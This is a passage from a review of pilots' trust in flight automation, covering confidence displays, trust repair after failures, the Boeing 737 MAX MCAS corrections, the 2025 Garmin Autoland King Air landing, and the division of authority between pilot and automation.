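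High trust in a certified function is usually justified, because the function very rarely fails. That trust becomes dangerous when the pilot extends it to conditions the record doesn't cover. The certification limits concern failures of the aircraft's systems. An automatic throttle can meet them and still not control speed in a mode that wasn't designed to, and they don't apply to an experimental aircraft whose software is still changing. In either situation, the pilot needs to know how well the automation will work now, which a long record of other flights can't show.

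### Showing how confident the system is

One solution is to display the automation's confidence in each decision. Suppose a decision aid is right in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and the two are equally common, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A pilot who would be right 60% of the time alone, in either kind of case, does best to always follow the aid if they know only its average. If they can see which cases are hard, they can follow the aid in the easy ones and use their own judgement in the others. They will then be right 77.5% of the time, with no improvement to the aid.

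McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with the aid, which used a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Correct advice mattered because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually.

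Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The better estimates are direct evidence of improved calibration, which is how closely pilots' beliefs match the aid's performance. The reversals are also consistent with better calibration, since a pilot who knows that the advice is doubtful should be readier to abandon it. If the display had simply made pilots more trusting, they would probably have persisted with bad advice for longer.

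The benefit depends on the system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If ice disrupts a sensor and the software doesn't detect it, the display may show high confidence in a wrong answer, and the pilot may follow that answer more readily than if there were no display. Taylor describes a similar difficulty with a virtual-reality cockpit for dogfights, which showed the pilot the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The developers found the figure hard to calculate and concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. They also had to slow the display because the software revised its estimate several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow.

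### Prompting people who rely on it too much

A pilot can also ignore a confidence display. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested whether a prompt would help when someone had relied on automation for too long. In their online simulation, people flew a drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy dropped to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

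Okamura and Yamada inferred overtrust from people's choices instead of asking for ratings. Because people could do better by hand in the storm, the program treated a person as overtrusting after they chose automatic inspection at two or more of three checkpoints there, including the latest. Depending on their group, the person then received a warning sign, a cartoon drone, a falling tone or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group received no prompt.

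Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints for the analysis. The control group chose manual inspection 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the later part of the storm, which was not a significant change. The reliability indicator was therefore not enough to make them take over. All four groups with prompts inspected by hand more often in the storm than before it, but only the group that received the written message chose manual inspection significantly more often than the control group, at 63%. That group was also better at telling damaged road from sound road (d′ = 0.92, compared with 0.38 for the control group, where 0 is guessing). It was right 72% of the time and the control group 60%, though the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant.

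More frequent takeovers can account for the higher accuracy. In the later part of the storm, people were right about 88% of the time when they inspected by hand, and the automation was right half the time. At those rates, doing 22% of inspections by hand would give an accuracy of about 58%, and doing 63% by hand would give about 74%, close to what the two groups achieved. People who read the message still left more than a third of the inspections to automation that was no better than chance.

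Taylor summarizes this experiment as showing that any kind of prompt improved calibration, which overstates the result. Only the written message did clearly better than no prompt, and the experiment could not distinguish better calibration from a general shift towards manual control. The weather never improved again, so nobody had to regain trust in the automation. A person who had become too suspicious of it would have looked as well calibrated as one who understood the effect of the storm. Some people may simply have obeyed the message. To distinguish these explanations, a later test would need to bring back good weather and check whether people returned to automatic inspection.

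The method is also harder to use in flight, because the prompting system has to determine whether the pilot or the automation would do better. Okamura and Yamada made this possible by setting the automation's accuracy themselves. A cockpit system would have to estimate that accuracy in unfamiliar weather, along with the skill of a pilot who may be tired or out of practice. If it wrongly rated the pilot above the automation, its prompt would encourage a harmful takeover.

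Prompts do have the advantage that pilots don't have to watch them. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) notes that constantly monitoring reliability information can add to workload, which has led researchers to show it selectively. One method, Pred-RC, decides whether to present a cue by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without it. Some pilots who tried Taylor's cockpit likewise wanted its display of who had the upper hand to appear only when they were on the defensive.

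### Guiding the pilot's attention

Another approach is to guide the pilot's attention. Smith and Schnell tested this in a live-flight experiment that simulated autonomous agents controlling the aircraft. Pilots did battle-related tasks with and without the guidance. With it, their trust and task performance rose and their workload fell.

These results are stronger evidence that the pilots used their attention better than that their trust became better calibrated. More trust would have improved calibration if the pilots had undertrusted the agents, but it would have led to overtrust if they already trusted them enough. It is also hard to say how much trust the agents deserved, since their control was only simulated. Lower workload may have made the pilots more comfortable with the agents without teaching them when an agent would fail.

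Guiding pilots' attention could still reduce the danger of overtrust, even if they trust the automation as much as before. In the gauge experiments, people detected faults well when they had nothing else to watch, so a system that prompts busy pilots to check the automation at the right moments might prevent some of the missed failures.

Researchers would need to test both a poor agent and a good one to find out whether such a system also improves calibration. Similarly, a test of NASA's landing program would need to include some bad recommendations.

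## How trust recovers after a failure

After a failure, a pilot's trust may recover because the automation performs well again, because the system explains or apologises for what happened, or because people find and correct the cause. Correcting the cause makes another failure less likely. A run of good flights only provides evidence that failures are rare, and an apology doesn't provide any, so trust can return even when the aircraft is no safer than before.

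No published experiment appears to have tested ways of restoring pilots' trust after a failure in flight. Nearly all the experiments on recovery used cars or ground robots, and the flights that Wang and colleagues analysed included no serious failures.

### Renewed good performance

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) measured the trust of 239 online participants as they watched a simulator recording of a self-driving car passing through ten intersections. They rated their trust after each one and could press the space bar to show that they wanted to take over. The car usually braked smoothly, but in most versions of the drive it sometimes braked late and hard, which Liu and colleagues treated as an error.

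In one version, trust started fairly high and rose over the first five intersections, then dropped sharply at the sixth, where the car made its first error. Trust rose again over the next three, but more slowly than at the start, and people regained only part of what they had lost. A second error, at the tenth intersection, lowered trust much less than the first.

Liu and colleagues think trust recovered slowly because people had learned that the car could make mistakes. If so, their lower trust may have been better calibrated than their initial trust, which was based on very little experience. People also had only three intersections to regain trust. In the worked example of Guo and Yang's model, trust also rises more slowly after the failure than it did at the start.

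People varied a good deal in their trust, and Liu and colleagues divided them into a "confident" group and a "skeptical" one. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more during the recovery.

*Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, a 2020 paper on simulated drone swarms, also supports the idea that better performance raises trust. People who watched short videos of a swarm with faulty drones trusted it more when a control method had reduced the faulty drones' effect on the rest. But the study compared a swarm that flew well with one that flew badly, so it provides little evidence of how long a person remembers a fault.

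A pilot may also regain trust well before the evidence justifies it. Suppose landing software fails on 1 landing in 50, and engineers install a fix that does nothing. The software still has a 36% chance of making 50 good landings in a row. The chance of an unbroken run doesn't fall to 5% until about 150 landings, or about 3,000 if the software fails on only 1 landing in 1,000. But a pilot who switches the software off after a failure sees none of its good landings, so trust may recover very slowly, as in Gao and Lee's model.

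### Apologies and explanations

After a failure, an autonomous aircraft can send the pilot an apology or an explanation within seconds. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers believe that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing people. In a cockpit, that information can help the pilot predict when the fault will happen again. Experiments on both apologies and explanations have had mixed results.

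In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested an apology on 30 university students who worked with a four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it succeeded once and then failed, after which it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

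| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered after the apology | 44% | 38% |

Trust rose although the robot had done nothing to show that it would succeed next time. Ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered more than ratings of its competence, so the students distinguished somewhat between a pleasant robot and a capable one. Trust fell further after the first apology among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, but five people are too few to establish a pattern.

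Every student received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without one. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) included a comparison group in *When Robots Say No*. They had 38 people play a computer game, fighting fires with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it was evacuating somebody, and returned 30 seconds later. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the other half saw the reason.

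Players rated their trust from 1 to 10. It fell from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who saw the reason and from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who didn't, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. But by the end of the game, trust was back to 7.89 in the first group and only 6.21 in the second. Players who saw the reason regained 98% of the trust they had lost and the others about half, even though the robot behaved the same way with both groups afterwards.

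The explanation may have helped because it was true and showed that the robot was still working towards the team's goal. A bad landing would be harder to explain so reassuringly. The curt "I'm busy" may also have annoyed people more than silence would have. On a longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, the explanation had almost no benefit. Scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it.

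The experiment closest to aviation involved a drone, though the participants did not fly it. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 military personnel videos of a search through two buildings. A small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. On the second floor it missed a danger, and the person in the video came upon a thief or a smoking bomb that did not explode. For half the participants, the drone then attributed the error to a camera fault and apologized.

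On a scale from 1 to 6, the civilians' trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 and then recovered to 3.29. It rose by 0.80 points among those who heard the apology and by 0.34 among those who did not. Participants gave the last rating before they knew whether the drone's next report was right, so even those who heard no apology regained some trust without new proof of the drone's competence. Kox and colleagues suggest that the quiet interval reassured people.

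Trust among the military personnel followed a similar course, falling from 4.19 to 2.71 and then recovering to 3.43, but the apology had no statistically significant effect. Some said afterwards that colleagues would admit "I was wrong" but would rarely say "I am sorry", so a plain admission of error might suit a military cockpit better than an apology. However, Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and a non-significant result in one group doesn't prove that the groups respond differently.

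It is uncertain how far these results apply to pilots. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment by Riley with 30 students and 34 professional pilots. The pilots used automation more, but the two groups responded similarly when its reliability changed. This gives some reason to expect pilots' trust to fall and recover as other people's does, but Riley did not test apologies or explanations.

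Messages also seem to lose their effect when failures continue. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed three times. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore how trustworthy people thought it was. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes evidence that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after a failure that follows a simpler message. A company that promises pilots that the nose will never drop again after take-off therefore risks losing more of their trust if its fix fails.

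### Warning people before a failure

Kox and colleagues also tested a warning before the failure. In one of the two buildings, the drone said how certain it was, for example that the floor ahead was clear "with 70% certainty". After the drone's mistake, civilians' trust was 0.43 points higher in that building than in the other. Military personnel also trusted the drone more overall when it stated its certainty, but this did not significantly reduce the drop in their trust after the mistake.

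It makes sense for trust to fall less after an error if the drone had said it was only 70% confident. If that figure is accurate, the drone will be wrong 3 times in 10 when it gives it, so a single error is weak evidence against the drone. An error is more surprising when the drone has said without qualification that the floor is clear. But if the drone always said 70% and was wrong half the time, the warning would keep pilots trusting it more than they should.

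### When trust recovers but performance does not

Suppose landing software swerves on touchdown, and a pilot's trust in it falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The trust threshold for the next landing is 0.65, so the pilot plans to land by hand. The system then apologises. If the apology restores 40% of the lost trust, as in the brick tasks, trust rises to 0.70 and the pilot leaves the software on, even though it is just as likely to swerve as before.

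An accurate explanation would be safer than an apology. If the pilot learns that the software swerves only when a wheel sensor is wet, they can land by hand in the rain and leave the software on in dry weather. Overall trust might rise less than after a good apology, but it would better match the software's reliability in each condition. Trust can also stay too low if engineers fix the sensor without telling the pilot, who then keeps avoiding software that works.

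None of the three message experiments can show whether a message improves calibration, because none compared a corrected fault with an uncorrected one. Researchers also need to record what people do after the message. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a suitable task in which a medicine-delivery robot fails a quarter of the time. After each failure, it gives a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The person then decides whether to let it make the next delivery alone or to steer it remotely. Adding a condition in which engineers had fixed the robot would show whether people relied on it more only when it had been fixed.

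### Enough trust for the next task

The usual measure of successful repair is whether trust returns to its old level. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for enough trust to do the next task, which they call "trust satisficing". If trust is too low, the team can raise it, or give the human more control for a while so that the task requires less trust.

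Fully restoring the trust of the pilot whose trust has fallen to 0.60 would take a rise of 0.25, but the next task may require less. If it is a cruise with a threshold of 0.40, the pilot already has enough trust and no repair is necessary. If it is a landing with a threshold of 0.65, a small rise would be enough. Alternatively, the software could fly the approach down to 500 feet and leave the rest to the pilot. If the threshold for that part of the approach is 0.50, the pilot can rely on the software at their current level of trust.

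Webb and Hunt developed the idea for search and rescue. Before a mission, the team would agree on when to change a robot's autonomy. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need closer human control. During the mission, the system would estimate people's trust from their behaviour and act before it fell too low. Afterwards, the team would review the records and consider whether another response would have worked better.

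Nobody has yet tested this outline as a whole, and estimating trust may be its weakest part. Existing physiological models are too imprecise to detect reliably that the pilot's trust is 0.05 below the threshold. Lowering the robot's autonomy is also risky, because a temporary return to manual landings could become permanent if the pilot never sees the software improve.

Restoring trust to its old level has a different weakness, because that level may have been wrong. If the pilot had overtrusted the software before it swerved, bringing trust back to 0.85 would make the pilot overtrust it again. Aiming for enough trust avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A pilot can have enough trust for a cruise and still overtrust software with a faulty sensor. Hou's comparator should request repair in that case. Webb and Hunt therefore include "trust dampening", such as a timely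 warning that a task may be too hard for the robot.

### Correcting a whole fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX

After a fatal design fault, pilots need evidence that the manufacturer has corrected the aircraft. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function new on the MAX.

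The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains in its review of the aircraft's return to service that these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual situations, such as near a stall. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

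In both crashes, a single sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so repeated commands added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

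Most pilots had no chance to form an accurate opinion of MCAS, because Boeing had not told them about it. In 2016, Boeing obtained the FAA's approval to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, according to the findings of a US House of Representatives committee, summarised in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The committee also found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on 80% of the fleet, because Boeing had tied it to an optional display. Boeing acknowledged this only after the Lion Air crash. It also tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

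Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. This was an interim measure. Pilots had new instructions, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had made these changes, among others:

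| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS activated repeatedly | It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the control column | A limit leaves pilots enough control to fly with the column alone |
| The disagreement alert was missing on most aircraft | The alert works on every MAX |
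| A rare computer fault required a quick response from the crew | A monitor detects and stops false commands to the stabiliser |

Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required US airline pilots to complete special training before flying the MAX again. The redesign matters more for safety than the new instructions because the FAA had decided that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Pilots could therefore trust the corrected aircraft even if they doubted that they would react perfectly.

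But pilots could not inspect the software themselves. They had to rely on Boeing and the FAA, whose credibility had suffered, so an assurance from either would have been weak evidence by itself. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

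The FAA invited nine foreign regulators to examine how it had originally certified the flight controls. It also asked a board of experts who had played no part in that certification to review Boeing's corrections, and airline crews from several countries tried the changes and the training. Boeing's *737 Updates* also describes changes to the company, including a new organisation to oversee product safety. The outside reviews probably gave pilots better reason for confidence than Boeing's internal changes, because the reviewers had less to gain from a favourable result.

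### Pilots' confidence in the MAX

No survey appears to have measured the same pilots' trust before the crashes, during the grounding and after the return to service, so the size of the recovery is unknown and the only evidence is scattered accounts. Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines 737 captain, recalled a saying among pilots, "If it ain't Boeing, I ain't going", but MPR News' *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* (2019) describes that level of confidence as gone. Before the MAX returned, a spokesperson for American's pilots' union who had flown the plane for several hundred hours told Scripps News that "time will tell" and that the union did not want to rush its approval.

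Meylan (2021) reports interviews with eight pilots about how the design, development and regulation of the 737 MAX changed their view of those responsible for safety. More than 60% thought less of Boeing because of the MAX, and 75% had changed their view of the FAA, mostly because it had lost credibility. Yet all eight still trusted Boeing to build safe aircraft. Eight pilots can't represent the profession, but their answers show that a pilot can lose respect for a manufacturer and still be willing to fly its aircraft.

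The most favourable figures come from a readers' poll, Plane & Pilot's *Pilots Unafraid To Fly On Boeing 737 Max*. Of the respondents, 49% were extremely confident that Boeing and the FAA had got the design right this time, and 21% were fairly confident. About 64% said they would fly on the MAX on its first day back, while 13% said they never would. The respondents chose to take part, and many may have been thinking of flying as passengers. The corrections can't account for all of their confidence, since 35% said they would have flown on the MAX even if Boeing had not fully fixed the underlying problem.

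## Dividing authority between pilot and flight automation

Authority is the power to decide and carry out a flight action, including the power to override the other party. When Boeing corrected MCAS, it made the software more reliable and also reduced its authority, so MCAS can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. Reducing authority limits the harm software can do when it is wrong, but it also makes the software less able to help when the pilot is wrong or unconscious. Auto GCAS, for example, could not save a pilot who had passed out if it had to wait for permission.

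### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | How control changes hands | Exposure to trust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot may disengage at any time | The pilot | The pilot notices a problem and presses a switch | Overtrust makes takeovers late, and undertrust causes needless ones |
| The automation takes over briefly | The automation, unless the pilot overrides it | The automation acts for a few seconds and returns control | Undertrusting pilots switch it off beforehand, and overtrusting pilots fly with less margin |
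| The automation takes the whole flight or none of it | A pilot, a passenger or an automatic trigger | In one step, with nothing in between | Overtrusting pilots leave it on when they could do better, and undertrusting pilots cancel it when they need it |
| Control shifts with an estimate of the pilot's state or trust | A computer, within limits set by its designers | The computer offers, gives or takes control as the estimate changes | If the computer follows trust, it repeats the pilot's own error |

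Most flight tests let the pilot disengage the automation at any time. Ribbit's safety pilot could do so. When NASA tested its autonomy software on two Sikorsky helicopters, both carried a safety pilot from each organisation.

Auto GCAS is the clearest case of a brief takeover by automation. A similar function could help airliners avoid each other. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assume that an airliner with one pilot in the cockpit would fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres automatically while the pilot monitored. A pilot has little time to decide whether to trust such a function while it is acting, so trust matters mostly beforehand, when the pilot decides whether to leave it switched on and how much to rely on it.

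Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system for small aircraft, takes control of the whole flight. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it at any point but can't keep control of part of the flight while it is active. It can also activate automatically, because it treats a pilot who does nothing for long enough as incapacitated. Both pilots were conscious the first time Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

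### The King Air landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, took off from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over* that it was heading for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, less than an hour away. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes.

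According to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately. Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode, which brings an aircraft down when cabin pressure fails, and Autoland then engaged automatically. Autoland selected the airport the crew was already flying to. It broadcast its position and planned landing time, flew a wide circle southeast of the airport and landed on runway 30 right. The controller had cleared the King Air to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed.

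The company said the pilots decided to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and because the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Niles reports that both pilots stayed alert throughout and needed no medical treatment.

Early news reports said that the pilot was incapacitated. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) repeated this from Autoland's radio messages, but an editor's note now corrects it. *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (OECD, 2025) still lists the original headline. The messages are weak evidence of the pilots' condition because Autoland broadcasts the words "pilot incapacitation" as part of a fixed script.

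The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, and the tower controller described the King Air as having no radio. But another pilot in the area told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. The aviation news service The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots said they could talk only on that frequency. Someone else replied, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland." The crew could evidently still transmit, but not on the tower's frequency while Autoland was on.

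It is also unclear how automatic the activation was. The company's statement suggests that the loss of pressure was enough to engage Autoland. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers the first three aircraft types to have the system, describes a further step in which Autoland checks for a pilot response after the emergency descent and engages only if there is no input. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), Autoland engages if nobody has switched off the descent mode by the time the aircraft reaches a set altitude, normally 15,000 feet. The crew then has about two minutes to cancel before Autoland begins to steer.

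The King Air's settings may differ, but if it worked in either of these ways, the pilots had a chance to stop Autoland before it took control. They may have chosen not to, or been too busy with masks and checklists. These explanations would imply very different levels of trust, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the event.

The day after the landing, the King Air flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, where people can breathe without a pressurised cabin. This fits the company's account of a pressure fault but doesn't prove it. The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published a report by December 2026. No later emergency landing by Autoland is on record. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted one real-world activation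 as of October.

### A system certified for a different emergency

The FAA-approved flight manual for the King Air limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too, which conflicts with the manual. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use Autoland and that nobody may use it without an emergency. These statements leave unclear whether a fit pilot may use it in other kinds of emergency.

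The company relied on FAR 91.3, a US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, FAR 91.3 also lets the pilot depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires. Whether the King Air's crew acted within the rules therefore depends on whether their situation required them to leave Autoland on, and the FAA has not said publicly whether it did.

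The limit in the manual matters because Garmin and the FAA judged the system's safety by what would happen without it. If nobody on board can fly, the aircraft will very probably crash, so even an imperfect automatic landing is a great improvement. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this reasoning allowed the company to meet lower reliability standards than those for airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. Garmin and the FAA would not specify which requirements they had relaxed.

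Autoland also can't detect other aircraft, doesn't follow collision-avoidance commands and won't abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. A conscious pilot can compensate by disconnecting it in time, but only if the pilot knows about these limits. The Air Current found that the manual doesn't mention that Autoland can't abandon a landing. It was also unclear whether any operator had trained its pilots to supervise Autoland.

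In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had clear information about Autoland's purpose, which counted against using it, and little about its process. They may still have been right to leave it on, but the safe landing doesn't prove it, because even a system that failed one time in ten would usually land safely. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that the success would do much to make such systems normal. If so, one flight may lead pilots to trust Autoland for a use that its certification doesn't cover.

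### Should authority follow trust?

One proposal is to give automation more authority when the pilot trusts it and less when the pilot doesn't. The main argument for this is that pilots switch off systems they distrust, as some F-16 units did with Auto GCAS. A pilot who would refuse a fully automatic landing might still accept a partly automatic one, and would keep seeing how the software performs. A pilot can also doubt the automation because of information the software lacks, such as a radio call about birds near the runway.

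The main argument against having a computer divide authority according to the pilot's trust is that this trust may not match the software's reliability. A pilot who has seen a hundred good landings on dry runways may trust the software just as much on a wet runway, where it fails more often. The computer would then give the software more authority when it should have less. If the pilot trusted good software too little, the computer would give control to the pilot, who would do worse than the software.

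To decide who should fly, we need to compare risks. Let R_A be the risk of leaving the automation in control, allowing for the chance that the pilot catches a fault in time. Let R_M be the risk of flying the rest by hand and R_H the extra risk of the handover itself. Taking over is safer only if:

R_M + R_H < R_A

The figures below are hypothetical serious accidents per million landings. In each case, flying by hand has a risk of 3 and the handover adds 2, so taking over has a total risk of 5.

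| Hypothetical case | Actual R_A | Pilot's estimate of R_A | Pilot's choice | Safer choice | Risk added by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry runway, well-informed pilot | 4 | 4 | Leave it on | Leave it on | 0 |
| Dry runway, pilot alarmed by a story | 4 | 8 | Take over | Leave it on | 1 |
| Wet runway, pilot used to dry ones | 20 | 4 | Leave it on | Take over | 15 |

The pilot applies the rule correctly every time but reaches the wrong answer twice because they misestimate R_A. A needless takeover can never add more than R_M + R_H, which is 5 here, while the harm from relying on bad automation grows with how bad it is. This is a reason to let pilots disengage the automation even if they sometimes do so needlessly, provided the handover is safe.

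The handover may not be safe close to the ground. At 3,000 feet, R_H might be only 0.5, so taking over would carry a risk of 3.5 and be safer than the automation even on the dry runway. At 50 feet, R_H might be 30, and leaving the automation on would be safer even on the wet runway. Nobody has measured these values for an autonomous landing, but a pilot clearly has less time to regain control at 50 feet. Since the trust threshold also rises near the ground, pilots may feel the strongest urge to take over where a handover is most dangerous, so a pilot with doubts about the landing should act on them early.

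The same comparison shows why the pilots' condition mattered in Colorado. Suppose Autoland failed on 10 of every 10,000 emergency flights. If nobody could fly, it should stay on. If two fit pilots could take over with a risk of only 3 in 10,000, they should cancel it. But if ice, mountains and a possible shortage of oxygen raised the risk of taking over to 20 in 10,000, they should leave it on. The crew had no published failure rate for Autoland and only minutes to judge the risk of flying the plane themselves.

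### Errors in the estimate

A computer that assigned control by trust would have to measure trust, and the physiological models tested at a desk had typical errors of 0.12 to 0.13. Such a computer might hand over control when its estimate falls below 0.65. If a pilot's trust is 0.70 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, about one estimate in three will fall below that cut-off by chance, and each would cause a handover that the pilot had no reason to expect.

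Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would reduce false handovers to about 2% of estimates. But the computer would then usually miss a real loss of trust, because if the pilot's trust had fallen to 0.55, about 80% of estimates would still be above the cut-off. Averaging many readings would help only if their errors were independent, and errors that come from one tired or excited pilot probably aren't.

Estimates of the pilot's state are a better basis for adjusting control than estimates of the pilot's trust. A pilot who is asleep or unconscious can't fly safely by hand, so detecting either condition gives the computer information about R_M. An estimate of trust reflects only the pilot's opinion of R_A. State estimates can still be wrong. In Colorado, the equipment announced that the pilot was incapacitated while two fit pilots were watching it fly. The mistake did them no apparent harm, but controllers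 cleared an airport for a crew they couldn't talk to.

### Airliners with one pilot in the cockpit

The same problems arise in plans to fly airliners with fewer pilots. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would rest during cruise while the other stayed at the controls. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. In both cases, automation or people on the ground would have to take over some of the second pilot's work.

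Rutten and colleagues state that European rules require two pilots on commercial flights if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a turbojet, and let only certain turboprops fly with one, under set conditions. The rules do allow "controlled rest", when one pilot naps during the flight. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, and the pilot must then have 20 minutes to wake up fully and a briefing before taking control. The proposed single-pilot periods, which the rules do not allow on large airliners, would last 120 to 150 minutes.

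The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. The research concluded that equal safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits, even if one pilot flies alone only during cruise. The main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. The conclusion reflects a lack of evidence and does not rule out such operations in the future.

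The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and calls the risks "beyond tolerable levels". Its members have jobs at stake as well as safety, but the federation bases its judgment partly on EASA's own list of problems.

Several of these problems involve handover. Rutten and colleagues cite earlier research in which grogginess lasted up to 35 minutes after waking. If something goes wrong during a rest period, the pilot at the controls has to deal with it, wake the resting pilot and brief them. In simulator tests, most participants had difficulty standing by for the full recovery period after waking, and some thought a fixed period was unrealistic, especially if the resting pilot was the captain.

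The simulator results are mixed. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after a single-pilot period as without one, and grogginess had no visible effect on their performance. But they reported difficulty working as a crew again, and one of the experiments had few participants. In another test, a pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake after the second pilot came back. Pilots who called their colleague early in the medical emergency had less work than those who waited.

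Research by Rutten and colleagues can't show how much better a new cockpit would perform, because manufacturers had not given them details of the proposed systems. EASA wants to develop those technologies in two-pilot flying first. It suggests that a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness might later allow new ways of operating, if the data show that it improves safety.

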